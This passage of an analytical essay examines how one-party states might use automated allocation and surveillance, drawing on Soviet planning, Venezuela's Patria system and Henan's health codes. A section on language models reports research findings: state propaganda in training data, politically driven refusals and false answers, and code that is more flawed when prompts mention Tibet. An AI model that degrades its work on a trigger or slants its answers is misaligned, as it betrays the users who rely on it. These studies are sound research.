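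Food relief in the Soviet Union also followed an allocation rule. According to Gregory and Harrison, the state deliberately sent food to people who could still work in the fields and denied it to those already in hospital from hunger. This rule makes sense if the objective is next year's harvest and the lives of people too weak to work are given no weight. After the famine, Moscow sent extra tractors to the provinces with the most Ukrainians. Grain production there had recovered by 1936, but the rural population had still not recovered in 1939.

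## How a governing elite could reward and punish through automated allocation

Molotov's commission read its letters one at a time, but a computerised system for handing out loans or food works in stages. People register, the state gathers data about them, software turns the data into a score, and a cut-off determines who gets the good. Someone then has to deliver it. The state may later take it away, and the person who loses it may or may not be able to appeal. A governing elite could favour its supporters at any of these stages, but the stages differ in how many people would have to cooperate and how easily outsiders would notice.

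### Registration and data

Officials who leave a district off the register deny its residents everything the system hands out. They also give up their hold over those residents, who have no benefits to lose by opposing the government. A party that wants influence would therefore usually register nearly everyone, and Venezuela's ruling party has come close to doing so.

Between 2012 and 2020, Venezuela's income per person fell by 73.8 per cent. According to *Social Policy in Venezuela’s Bolivarian Revolution* (2026), the government responded by replacing universal programmes with payments and goods distributed at its discretion and increasingly shaped by politics. It began distributing boxes of subsidised food in 2016 (Rodríguez, *How Clientelism Works*, 2024). Axios' *Votes for butter* (2018) dates the fatherland card, an identity card that gives access to benefits, to the end of 2016. The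 card works with an online platform, the Patria System. By July 2026 the platform had about 20 million users, roughly 90 per cent of the country's adults, according to Puyosa and Azpúrua's *Venezuela’s Digital Repression and Surveillance System* (2026).

The platform collects far more information than it needs to check who is poor. DFRLab's *Watch the Watchers* (2026), a study from the Atlantic Council think tank, reports that users must keep answering surveys about their income and spending to stay eligible. They also give details of their relatives, the people they exchange money with and anyone who borrows their car, so the database covers people who never signed up. The platform's web address belongs to the ruling socialist party, not a state agency.

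The party presumably also wants to know how each person votes, but it cannot learn this from the database. On election days, party staff at kiosks called red points near the polling stations scan voters' cards, then call benefit recipients who have not turned up. The scan shows only that a person has voted. In 2018 a rumour spread that the code on the card revealed how its holder voted. DFRLab says this is technically impossible, but some people believed it and felt more pressure to vote for the government.

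### Scores and cut-offs

Political favours are probably easiest to hide inside a score. Suppose a state bank can fund 300 loans and 1,000 firms apply, 200 of them loyal to the ruling party. Each firm's score is its percentage chance of repaying, and scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100 among both the loyal firms and the rest. The bank sets the cut-off at 85, so 30 per cent of each group pass.

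The bank then adds 5 points to the score of every loyal firm. At the old cut-off, 320 firms would pass, so the bank has to raise the cut-off to 86. A loyal firm now needs a score of 81 before the added points, while any other firm needs 86.

| | No bonus | 5-point bonus | 20-point bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 85 | 86 | 89 |
| Loyal firms approved | 60 (30%) | 76 (38%) | 124 (62%) |
| Other firms approved | 240 (30%) | 224 (28%) | 176 (22%) |
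| Loans that change hands | 0 | 16 | 64 |
| Expected defaults | 22.5 | 22.9 | 28.9 |

With a 5-point bonus, only 16 loans go to different firms. The firms that lose them scored between 85 and 86, and the firms that replace them scored between 81 and 85 before the bonus, so the bank can expect less than one extra default. Each losing firm missed the cut-off by less than a point, as some firms would under any rule. The bank doesn't need a category called "loyalty", since it could award the points for belonging to a business association that the party runs. A single rejected owner could not notice the gap between 38 and 28 per cent, although an auditor with all 1,000 records might.

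A 20-point bonus for loyal firms shifts four times as many loans to them as a 5-point bonus but causes sixteen times as many extra defaults, because with the larger bonus the bank has to accept weaker ones and turn away stronger rivals.

A small bonus costs little and is hard to detect, but it also has little political value. It changes the result for only 16 of the 200 loyal firms. Another 60 would have got their loans anyway, and 124 still get nothing. Even the 16 don't know they owe their loans to the party, so they have no particular reason to be grateful. If the party tells them, they may tell others. A small adjustment also can't punish a critic whose firm has a high score. Under the original cut-off, a firm with a score of 95 would get its loan unless the bank took off more than 10 points, and an owner who had always repaid on time might well guess why the loan was refused.

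The leadership could also change the approval cut-off for everyone, for example by approving more applicants just before an election. It would not need to know who was loyal, but it would have to find the extra money, and some of that money would go to firms that will never support the party.

### Delivery

The people who hand over the goods can still change who gets them. In Venezuela, a committee of nine distributes the food boxes in each community, and Rodríguez reports that pro-government organisations appoint most of its members. A neighbour then takes the boxes to nearby families, usually no more than 15, and is likely to know which of them go to opposition rallies. A committee member in Miranda state defended serving government supporters first when food ran short, saying "if we have to prioritize, we prioritize". One recipient in Caracas said a group of residents stopped getting boxes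 after opposition legislators visited them. Freddy Bernal, who ran the programme until 2020, called the accusation of political bias "a complete lie".

None of this requires AI, or even a database. When Rodríguez studied the programme, the government encouraged households to register for the boxes through the Patria System but did not require it. The European Union's asylum agency says people need the card to get a box. The government may have tightened the rule since, or practice may vary from place to place.

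Venezuela's leadership has the same trouble controlling the local committees that hand out food boxes as Soviet ministers had with factory managers. A committee member may put her cousins ahead of loyal party members without anyone in Caracas knowing. Sending payments straight to people's phones would avoid this, and Venezuelans already receive cash bonuses and pay for subsidised fuel through Patria apps. The leadership would then have more direct control over each household, but it would lose the committee members' knowledge of their neighbours.

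### Withdrawal and appeal

The clearest recent case of officials cutting off access for a political reason is from Henan, China. In April 2022, several small rural banks there stopped paying out deposits, and hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. During the covid pandemic, everyone in China needed a green health code on their phone to move around freely, and a red code could mean quarantine. SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that some depositors arrived with green codes, which turned red after they were recognised as having a grievance against the banks.

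The city's discipline inspectors found that 1,317 depositors had received red health codes. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, two officials made the decision and told three other people to carry it out, including a manager at the company that handled the city's data. The case therefore involved a human order and a database, and AI did not choose the targets. The red codes clearly harmed the depositors by restricting their movements for a reason unrelated to health.

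The authorities announced on 22 June 2022 that they had punished all five. Feng Xianbin, the more senior of the two who gave the order, lost his post, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, but legal experts said liability for invading the depositors' privacy was still unresolved. Sixth Tone also reported that depositors' codes were still turning red the following month, and that only 446 of the 1,317 had been in Zhengzhou.

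The officials' pretext was easy to detect because a red code was supposed to mean a risk of infection. People who had been nowhere near an outbreak knew that something was wrong, and they could compare phones and work out that what they had in common was a bank account. The firms in the loan example could not detect a pretext this way, because a credit score has no such obvious meaning.

The depositors got a response by going public, not through a formal appeal. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, write that the health code system put people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to challenge the decision. Even a good appeals office might have been too slow, since a red code lasting one weekend is enough to keep someone away from a Saturday protest. Higher authorities were willing to discipline city officials, but the case gives little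 evidence of what would have happened if the national leadership had given the order.

DFRLab reports that people in Venezuela who vote may get one-off bonuses and that people who abstain may lose benefits, but it does not measure how often either happens. The system has no published criteria for who gets what, so someone whose bonus stops cannot tell whether the government is punishing her or has run out of money. This uncertainty makes a punishment easy to deny, but it also makes the punishment less effective as a warning to others.

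An appeals procedure can also become a way to hand out favours. If a minister can overturn any refusal, his friends can get their loans on appeal even though the software applies the same rule to everyone. His exceptions would work much like Molotov's reserve of cars.

### Credit, power, permits and food compared

A ruling party that controls several scarce goods can choose which of them to use to reward or punish people. The ratings below are judgements about how each good normally reaches people, and local laws could change any of them.

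| Instrument | Smallest practical target | Speed of withdrawal | How easily officials can deny the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | One firm | Slow, usually when a loan comes up for renewal | Easily, because banks refuse risky borrowers every day |
| Electricity | One factory, but often a whole street of homes | Minutes | Easily during a shortage, otherwise with difficulty |
| Computing power | One customer's account | Minutes | Easily when refusing extra capacity, less so when closing an account |
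| Permits | One person or firm | Days, or at renewal | Easily, if the rules are so complex that most firms break some of them |
| Public contracts | One firm | Slow, usually at the next tender | Easily when judges score quality, less so when the lowest price wins |
| Jobs | One person | Days or weeks | Fairly easily for one dismissal, with difficulty for hundreds |
| Food | One household | The next delivery | Easily when deliveries are irregular, with difficulty when the neighbours get theirs |

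A governing elite can use credit and contracts to reward firms quietly, but a firm that already has its loan is safe until the loan comes up for renewal. Cutting off electricity or computing power works faster. But when the state cuts power to a factory, it also loses the factory's output, and computing power matters mainly to firms that use a lot of it, some of which could rent it abroad. Permits are probably the most useful instrument overall, since the government loses almost nothing by refusing one and the applicant often has nowhere else to go.

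A government that employs people has power over their whole income, and it may not need to dismiss anyone to use that power. WAER (2026), an American radio station, describes a Venezuelan teacher who earned 160 dollars a month. Less than 2 dollars of this was her official wage, and the rest was a monthly bonus and a food subsidy. The government has a financial reason to pay her this way, because bonuses don't add to its pension and severance costs. But the arrangement also makes nearly all of her income easier to withhold than a salary.

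Some of the better evidence of harm in Venezuela also concerns jobs and predates the fatherland card. In 2004 the government published the names of people who had signed a petition for a vote to remove the president. Research that Rodríguez cites found that the signers' wages and job prospects then got worse, and employers needed only the list of names to penalize them.

### Whether the food boxes won votes

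Venezuela's ruling party won 18 of 23 governorships in October 2017, despite food shortages and polls that had favoured the opposition. Penfold (2018), in *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections*, thinks it highly likely that the food boxes, the card and the red points helped. Some voters said they had to leave their cards at a red point while they voted, which could have made them doubt that the ballot was secret. Penfold also cites a telephone survey of 1,200 people by experts working for the opposition, in which 31 per cent of those who identified with the opposition both held the card and had voted for the government.

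That figure doesn't show that the card changed anyone's vote. Other numbers in the same paper suggest a modest effect. Among people registered for the food boxes, 63 per cent voted, compared with an official turnout of about 61 per cent nationally. Of those who voted, 60 per cent supported the government, compared with 54 per cent of all voters. Poor people were already more likely to support the government, so the boxes may not account for even these small gaps.

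Rodríguez points out a general problem with such comparisons. Government supporters are more willing to sign up for a government programme because they lose nothing by accepting its conditions, so they would be over-represented among the recipients even if officials offered the boxes to everyone on equal terms.

Rodríguez got around this problem by surveying 2,500 household heads to compare how deliveries changed in Barinas and Apure, two similar neighbouring states. The opposition appeared to have won the governorship of Barinas in November 2021, but the Supreme Court annulled the result and ordered a new election for 9 January 2022. Almost nobody had expected this. Apure had no repeat election.

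The repeat election nearly quadrupled the odds of getting at least one food box in Barinas. The number of boxes per household rose by an estimated 28 per cent, though this result is borderline significant. People who had voted for a third party in November were likely to get 26 per cent more boxes than people who had voted for the ruling party. The government therefore seems to have used the extra food to court voters it might win over rather than to reward loyal ones.

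The government still lost the election by 14 points. Voters who received more additional boxes were somewhat more likely to switch to the government, but the link is not statistically significant once Rodríguez accounts for differences between municipalities. This may be because the boxes supplied only about 7 per cent of the food an average household ate. The survey also relied on people remembering deliveries from months earlier and being honest about how they had voted, which some may have been afraid to do. It is still the best evidence on the boxes, and it shows that politics influenced when food arrived and who got more of it, but not that opponents went hungry as a punishment.

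By 2025 the boxes reached about 82 per cent of all households, and 63 per cent of those that were not poor, according to survey figures that EUAA cites. A benefit that goes to so many households is a weak reward for loyalty. Threatening to withdraw it may be more useful, because the threat applies to all of those households.

The threat seems to have lost some of its force after US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Reuters' *Distrust, desertions, and dwindling bonuses undermine Socialist Party’s grip on Venezuela* (2026) describes a door-to-door survey near the city of Maracaibo in which about half of the ruling party's members said they no longer supported it. Five of the 13 party members and local leaders Reuters spoke to said some payments or food parcels had stopped. In one municipality, members of armed pro-government groups who worked as motorcycle-taxi drivers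 were skipping marches, even though local authorities had threatened to revoke their permits. Reuters could not verify these accounts, and some members had other reasons to leave, such as fear of retribution if the opposition took power. But the Patria database was still running, which suggests that detailed records are not enough to keep people loyal when the benefits stop and the party's future looks uncertain.

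### Whether automation can reduce favouritism

Much favouritism comes from officials who decide individual cases, so a computer that applies one rule to everyone might reduce it. China's automatic pollution monitors support this, since reported pollution jumped as soon as local officials could no longer alter the readings. Automation might also help in Venezuela, where local committees distribute food, because a committee member with a grudge against a neighbour cannot withhold money sent straight to that neighbour's phone.

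On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI "minister" called Diella, which was to oversee all public procurement. He promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). A week later, Diella appeared on a screen in parliament and said it was there to help people, not to replace them, according to Fortune (2025). Tirfax News, a small news site, reported that Rama had earlier said AI would power 95 per cent of the procurement process and that he expected the system to be fully working by the end of 2026.

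It is unclear whether Diella has decided any tenders. In May 2026, Brojka's *AI in public Procurement* still described procurement as a role the prime minister had said Diella would take on. The German broadcaster DW notes that other people may write Diella's speeches. Albania is the only one of the three cases in which a government has said that AI will help allocate something, and so far it offers no good evidence of benefit or harm.

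Even if Diella evaluated every bid impartially, the officials who write the requirements and inspect the finished work could still take bribes or favour friends. A ministry that wanted a particular company to build a road could require bidders to have built a bridge of a certain length in the past three years, knowing that only that company had done so. Diella would then have to choose it. Officials could also hold an open tender and then let the winner do cheaper work than it had promised.

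Henan's health codes were already largely automatic, yet two officials bypassed the normal rule by giving an order. Automation therefore limits favouritism only as far as it restrains the people who can change or override the rule. A ruling party might automate the decisions of local and junior officials, which would reduce petty corruption, while its national leaders keep the power to make exceptions.

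## False reports and prediction errors in a one-party state

Automated decisions depend on records, and in a one-party state many of the people who make the records have reasons to lie. Factory managers want easy targets, local officials want to look competent, and citizens want to stay out of trouble. Even with honest records, software that predicts who is cheating or who might rebel makes mistakes, and the government has to choose between punishing more innocent people and missing more guilty ones.

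### Ten threats in a million people

A program gives everyone a risk score, and the police act on anyone who scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives (innocent people flagged), while raising it produces more false negatives (guilty people missed). Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Both errors can hurt a ruler. False positives create grievances and show people that obedience won't protect them. False negatives let opponents organise while the leadership believes the country is calm.

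In one example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is right about 99 per cent of the threats and 99 per cent of everyone else, it catches about ten threats and wrongly flags about 10,000 innocent people. Gregory and Harrison quote Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the Great Terror of 1937–38 for Stalin: "Better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away." Arresting everyone this system flagged would make about a thousand innocent people suffer for each real threat.

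A government could check the alerts before arresting anyone. If each check took an officer one day, about 40 officers could check them all in a year, and a city of a million could afford that many. A second test that was equally accurate and made unrelated errors would cut the false alarms to about 100, but two programs that read the same phone records would probably make many of the same mistakes. Checks by people would also be slower, and speed was part of what made automation attractive.

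Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove the trade-off. Any imperfect test has this trade-off, but a better test can reduce both kinds of error. In the invented example below, harmless people's risk scores form a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Real threats' scores form a similar curve, centred on 2 with the old model and on 4 with the better one.

| Threshold | Harmless people flagged | Threats missed, old model | Threats missed, better model |
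|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | Almost none |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 2% |

At a threshold of 2, the better model misses far fewer threats without flagging any more harmless people. But it still flags more than 20,000 harmless people in a million. The police could cut that number to ten by raising the threshold to about 4.3, but they would then catch only about four of the ten threats. People also adapt, and if those who pose a threat switch to coded language or leave their phones at home, their scores move back towards everyone else's.

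### Why false reports are easier to find than dissidents

A much larger share of alerts is correct when the offence is common. Suppose 2,000 of a country's 10,000 factories send false reports to their ministry. A test that is 99 per cent accurate flags 1,980 of them and only 80 honest factories, so 96 per cent of its alerts are correct. The next table gives the share of correct alerts for different base rates, meaning the proportion of people or firms that are guilty.

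| Base rate | Test 99% accurate | Test 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 50% |
| 1 in 5 | 96% | 69% |

Even a mediocre test is useful when a fifth of factories cheat. The Zhejiang system for catching dishonest officials, where investigators confirmed 73 per cent of red alerts, fits this pattern. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is much better at confirming the identity of a known suspect than at picking unknown dissidents out of a crowd. Most economic checks are the easier kind, because a planner has a list of firms and knows what each was supposed to deliver. The dilemma therefore applies only weakly to economic control, except for rare events such as sabotage.

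Deciding what to do about the guilty is harder when an offence is common. Dismissing 1,980 managers would remove a fifth of the country's factory managers, and their successors would face the same pressures. Some offences also keep production going. Gregory and Harrison report that Soviet planners made so many mistakes that enterprises could not carry out the planners' orders without unauthorised trades, one of which involved a suitcase full of cigarettes. If software had stopped all such trades without improving the plans, output would probably have fallen.

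### The labour laws of the 1940s

The Soviet state made both kinds of error on a huge scale when it tried to punish bad workers. A law of 26 June 1940 made it a crime to be absent without permission, or to idle on the job, for twenty minutes. The penalty was up to six months' corrective labour at the offender's own workplace, with a 25 per cent pay cut. Repeat offences counted as quitting without permission, which carried two to four months in prison. It was also a crime for managers not to report offenders.

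The 1947 records of eight industrial ministries show almost a third of a million "labour desertions" but fewer than 55,000 convictions, about 16 per cent of the cases. Yet the courts also punished many people who had done nothing seriously wrong. If a commuter bus broke down, scores of passengers could become criminals by arriving late for work. From 1940 to mid-1955, Soviet courts and tribunals passed 35.8 million sentences for offences of all kinds, in a country of roughly 100 million adults.

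A low threshold for punishment cannot explain why officials both punished innocent workers and missed many deserters, because it should have caught most of the deserters. Officials made both errors because they had little idea who was working hard, and because workers and managers deliberately made the records less accurate. Managers who needed their workers' goodwill tolerated lateness and under-reported it, and workers and managers covered up each other's failings. Managers did pursue people who quit, since losing them put the plan at risk. But in the countryside, police and courts helped villagers shelter young people who had run away from factories or technical schools.

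The leadership responded by rewarding informers and giving local officials quotas for arrests and convictions. Some officials had already faced daily confession quotas during the Great Terror. A quota may reduce the number of guilty people who escape, but police who run out of suspects can meet it by arresting innocent people.

An electronic gate would have recorded who was late, and tracking data from the bus would have shown why. But the manager would still have needed his workers' goodwill, and could have approved their absences afterwards.

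### Blaming the manager or the plan

A factory may miss its target because its manager shirked or because the plan was impossible. Markevich's *The Dictator's Dilemma* models a ruler who cannot tell which happened, although the manager can. Punishment makes a shirking manager do the work, but an order that was impossible from the start also needs extra resources. If the order is important enough, the ruler punishes the manager and provides extra resources at the same time.

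For a less important order, doing both may cost more than the order is worth. The ruler then sometimes punishes the manager and sometimes gives up. Let α be the chance that an order contains a mistake, Q the value of getting it carried out, and C the cost of punishing. In equilibrium, the manager shirks on a feasible order with probability

(α/(1 − α)) × (C/(Q − C)).

Suppose that Q is 100 and C is 20. If half of all orders contain mistakes, the manager shirks on 25 per cent of the feasible orders. If only a fifth do, she shirks on about 6 per cent, because she can less easily blame a failure on the plan. So AI that drew up more realistic plans could improve discipline without closer monitoring. This assumes that the ruler knows how often his own orders are wrong, which Stalin probably did not.

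### What censorship does to the data

People who fear punishment say less, so the government has less information to learn from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and argues that AI performs worse as repression increases.

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, using a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score political sensitivity. Training on more censored posts barely improved the results, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the government did not censor, improved them significantly. Yang found that accuracy in censorship fell especially in political crises, when a ruler most needs it.

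Yang and Roberts (2023) point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can help authoritarian governments repress people. This help has limits. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) notes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on Western platforms, and that human censors still decide ambiguous cases. In November 2022, protesters against covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect.

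*Spirals of Delusion*, by Farrell, Newman and Wallace, applies a similar argument to the ruler's own decisions. Officials manipulate any number that affects their careers, and in a country with little open criticism, a program's mistakes can reinforce themselves. Suppose a tenth of the factories in each of two provinces cheat, but the first has more past convictions, so a program sends 90 of the country's 100 inspectors there and 10 to the second. Each inspects one factory. They find nine cheats in the first province and one in the second, so the new data seem to show that the program was right.

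Random factory inspections would expose this mistake, and a dictatorship can carry them out without allowing a free press. But someone has to be willing to report the results. Stalin relied on Gosplan for honest reports, and its head, Nikolai Voznesensky, was one of his favourites until rivals turned Stalin against him and Stalin had him shot. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how this problem gets worse over time. In the model, repression raises the stakes for a dictator, who then values loyalty more and competence less, which makes bad decisions more likely.

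Farrell later called the claims in the joint essay plausible but unproven. One reader of his post objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with informers and local reports, and may not need especially good data on public opinion. The objection seems right about the party's survival in ordinary times. Yang's experiment concerns censorship, so it is much better evidence about predicting protests than about predicting electricity demand.

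### Language models trained on censored text

A modern planning office would probably use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read reports and draft decisions. Censorship can affect these models through the text they learn from or through rules about what they may say. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) showed the first effect in simpler software. Programs trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, associated words such as "democracy" with very different adjectives than programs trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia did.

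In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found more than 3.1 million documents matching Chinese state-coordinated media in a public training dataset, about 1.6 per cent of its Chinese-language documents. When they gave a model extra training on scripted state news, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. The experiment is good evidence that propaganda in the training data can change a model's answers, even if nobody orders the developer to change them.

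Government rules seem to affect whether language models refuse political questions more than training data does. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, while none of the others refused more than 3 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. If training data were the main cause, asking in English should have removed most of the gap in refusals, but the language mattered much less than where the model came from. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

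Companies outside China restrict answers too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia and found refusals or omissions in models from all three. These mostly suited the developer's home audience.

China's rules for AI models contain a version of the calibration dilemma. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (CEIAS, 2026) reports that a model must respond acceptably to at least 90 per cent of a 2,000-question test set and wrongly refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless questions. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On politically sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi model switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers, even when asked about places like Australia. The models answered most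 economic and technological questions clearly, which is reassuring for a planner, although CEIAS asked each question only once per language and used another AI model to score the answers.

Political training might still affect technical work. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reports that 19 per cent of the code from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had security flaws when the instructions mentioned no particular client or place. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike speculates that training the model to follow party values taught it to associate certain words with bad behaviour. If it is right, a government could get worse software for the regions where it most fears unrest.

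Leaders can avoid some of these problems by using a private, unrestricted version of a model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's reasoning often contained sensitive material that its final answer left out, so the restrictions had not erased the information. But a private version could not recover complaints that people were too frightened to write down.

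### Targets that bring rewards

Fear makes people hide information, but rewards can distort it too. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to suppress alerts when China's central government demands stability and to inflate them when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have an incentive to overstate its accuracy.

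Soviet ministries manipulated their targets by controlling what planners at Gosplan saw. They proposed modest targets while quietly giving their own enterprises harder ones. They also withheld figures, citing national security, and in April 1933 Gosplan complained that their plans were too incomplete to use.

Managers can game a target without falsifying records. Suppose a ministry pays a repair depot for each tractor it fixes. A proper repair takes ten hours, while a quick one takes four but lasts only a month. With 400 hours of labour, the depot can truthfully report 40 proper repairs or 100 quick ones. The ministry could use software to identify tractors that come back and pay only for repairs that last. The depot would then have a reason to turn away the most badly damaged tractors, and the ministry would have to change the rule again.

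### Records that officials do not write

Many useful records do not depend on anyone's honesty, and this is the best reply to these doubts. China's automatic pollution monitors showed how much difference such records can make, and the same approach could work for factories. Suppose a steelworks reports 1,000 tonnes of output and each tonne takes 500 kilowatt-hours. If the meter shows 300,000 kilowatt-hours, the works had enough electricity for only 600 tonnes. To hide the lie, the manager would have to waste electricity, get the railway to record wagons that never ran, and find a customer to pay for steel that never arrived.

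These cross-checks are weaker when both sides benefit from the same lie. In a market, a customer who pays for missing steel loses money and will normally complain. A state firm with a soft budget constraint has less reason to complain, so its manager may accept a false invoice in return for a favour. Cross-checks therefore work best when a machine makes the record or when the two sides gain from reporting different things.

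Surveillance can also produce data that censorship does not remove. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that these data could offset some of the harm that censorship does to AI research. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) describes work by the economist David Yang and colleagues, who found that states like China may have a decisive advantage in facial recognition. A camera can record a person's visit to a shop even if she never says what she thinks, but a planner cannot learn from the recording what she had hoped to buy.

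This table compares what a state could learn from records that managers do not write. The entries are judgements, and the quality of the equipment would affect all of them.

| Economic fact | Possible record | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Electricity meters | Whether the power made anything useful |
| Shipments | Weighbridges and vehicle tracking | What is in the crates and whether it works |
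| Payments | Bank transfers | Cash, barter and favours |
| Land sown | Satellite images | How well farmers look after the crop |
| Attendance | Electronic gates | How hard people work |
| Quality | Tests, returns and breakdowns | Faults that appear years later |
| Wants | Purchases | Demand for goods that shops do not stock |

The Soviet archives support the distinction between what officials can count and what they need to know. Stalin's officials could make collective farms sow more land, but they could not tell whether anyone was farming it well, and yields collapsed. In industry, attempts to find an objective standard for a normal day's effort failed. AI could do better by comparing thousands of similar farms or workshops, since an unusually low yield on good soil suggests something is wrong. But officials would still find it hard to tell whether the cause was laziness or a broken pump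 without sending someone to look.

When the state is the only supplier, quality and what people want are the hardest things to measure, because high sales don't mean that customers are satisfied. Unhappy customers might complain, but only if they believe it is safe. A leadership that mainly wants steel, grain and tax revenue could therefore check most of what it cares about, but one that wanted good hospitals would still need patients and doctors to tell it the truth.

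## Why command economies lasted and why most of them ended

The Soviet command economy lasted about sixty years despite false reports and badly aimed punishments. Stalin and his colleagues built it in the early 1930s, and it ended with the Soviet Union in December 1991. Mises and Hayek had given economists good reasons to expect an earlier end, and Gregory (2004), in *The Political Economy of Stalinism*, calls the system's durability puzzling. The explanation matters for AI because some of the methods that held the system together came to require more resources over time, and AI could reverse that.

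### Growth and decline

Total Soviet output grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1928 to 1970, according to *Rise and decline of the Soviet economy*. Growth then fell to 3.7 per cent a year in 1970–75 and 2.0 per cent in 1980–85. Other estimates differ a good deal, partly because factories exaggerated their output. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, compares the official figures with those of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and of Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet critic of the official statistics:

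| Estimate | Growth per year, 1960s | Growth per year, early 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 6–8% | 3.5% |
| CIA | Nearly 5% | Under 2% |
| Khanin | 4% | Under 1% |

All three show a sharp slowdown. The Soviet Union had been slowly catching up with the United States, but this stopped in 1973, when its output per head was a little over a third of the American level.

Much of the early growth came from moving people off farms. In 1928, 87 per cent of Soviet workers were in agriculture but produced only 48 per cent of output, so the average worker elsewhere produced about seven times as much. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, calculate that moving a tenth of the workforce out of farming would have raised output by 34 per cent if productivity in each sector had stayed the same. A government can force such a move without knowing much about individual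 factories, but this source of growth runs out as fewer workers are left on farms.

Simulations that Zhuravskaya and colleagues survey suggest that Stalin's policies left productivity about 10 per cent below the tsarist trend in agriculture and 7 per cent below it in manufacturing. On balance, the economy did no better in the 1930s than it would have done on its pre-revolutionary path. Some studies in the survey disagree, and nobody can observe how Russia would have developed without Stalin, but the early growth is weaker evidence for planning than it once seemed.

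The cause of the later decline is less obvious. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) find that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. Japan and South Korea also relied on heavy investment and did much better. Easterly and Fischer attribute the weak Soviet growth to a low elasticity of substitution in industry, meaning that machines could not easily replace workers.

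Suppose workers and machines start out equally important and the number of workers never changes. With an elasticity of 1, each doubling of the number of machines raises output by 41 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.4, the first doubling raises output by 30 per cent, the second by 13 per cent and the third by 5 per cent, because there are too few people to run the new machines.

Soviet managers had little reason to save labour. They hoarded workers because the state paid the wages and spare workers helped them meet sudden demands. The 2022 version of the survey by Zhuravskaya and colleagues attributes the slowdown to the system's failure to give people incentives, and poor incentives may partly explain why machines replaced so few workers. If so, a manager in the same position would probably also have left AI that could do people's work unused, even though it would seem to be the ideal remedy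 for the slowdown.

### How planners got by without good information

Planners could not calculate the best use of each good, but they found ways to avoid disaster. Gregory cites a 1977 article by the economist Raymond Powell, who suggested that officials learned which shortages were serious from the petitions, complaints and emergency telephone calls they received. These signals did not make the economy efficient.

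Planners also gave most customers roughly what they had received the year before, a habit known as planning from the achieved level. One supply official said his agency allocated materials "on the basis of feel". Gregory and Harrison show that this quickly settled disputes over motor vehicles. Planners filled only 15 per cent of orders in 1932, but half by the end of 1934 and almost 90 per cent by early 1937. Production had risen, and customers had stopped asking for much more than they expected to get.

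Basing each year's allocations on the previous year's saved a great deal of arguing, but it preserved early mistakes. A factory that received too much steel in the first year went on receiving too much. An AI planner could work out a fresh allocation every quarter with almost no effort, which would probably be an improvement. But it would also reopen the quarrels that the old habit had settled, since every new plan would leave someone with less steel than they had come to expect.

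The leadership reserved its attention and money for its highest priorities, which were usually military. This helps explain how a fairly poor country built nuclear weapons and a space programme. Gregory and Harrison add that the decisive information about where to invest often came from watching progress abroad. Soviet leaders could see that a jet engine or an atomic bomb was worth having because another country had already built one.

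### What obedience cost

Planners also needed people to obey. Harrison argues that the leadership combined several methods of enforcement, which together formed one equilibrium. A calculating ruler would spend more on whichever method bought the most obedience per extra rouble, until they all bought the same amount. If he did this well, all the methods would become unaffordable at about the same time. This would explain how a system could look stable for decades and then collapse quickly, though Harrison offers it as a theory and does not measure the returns to each method.

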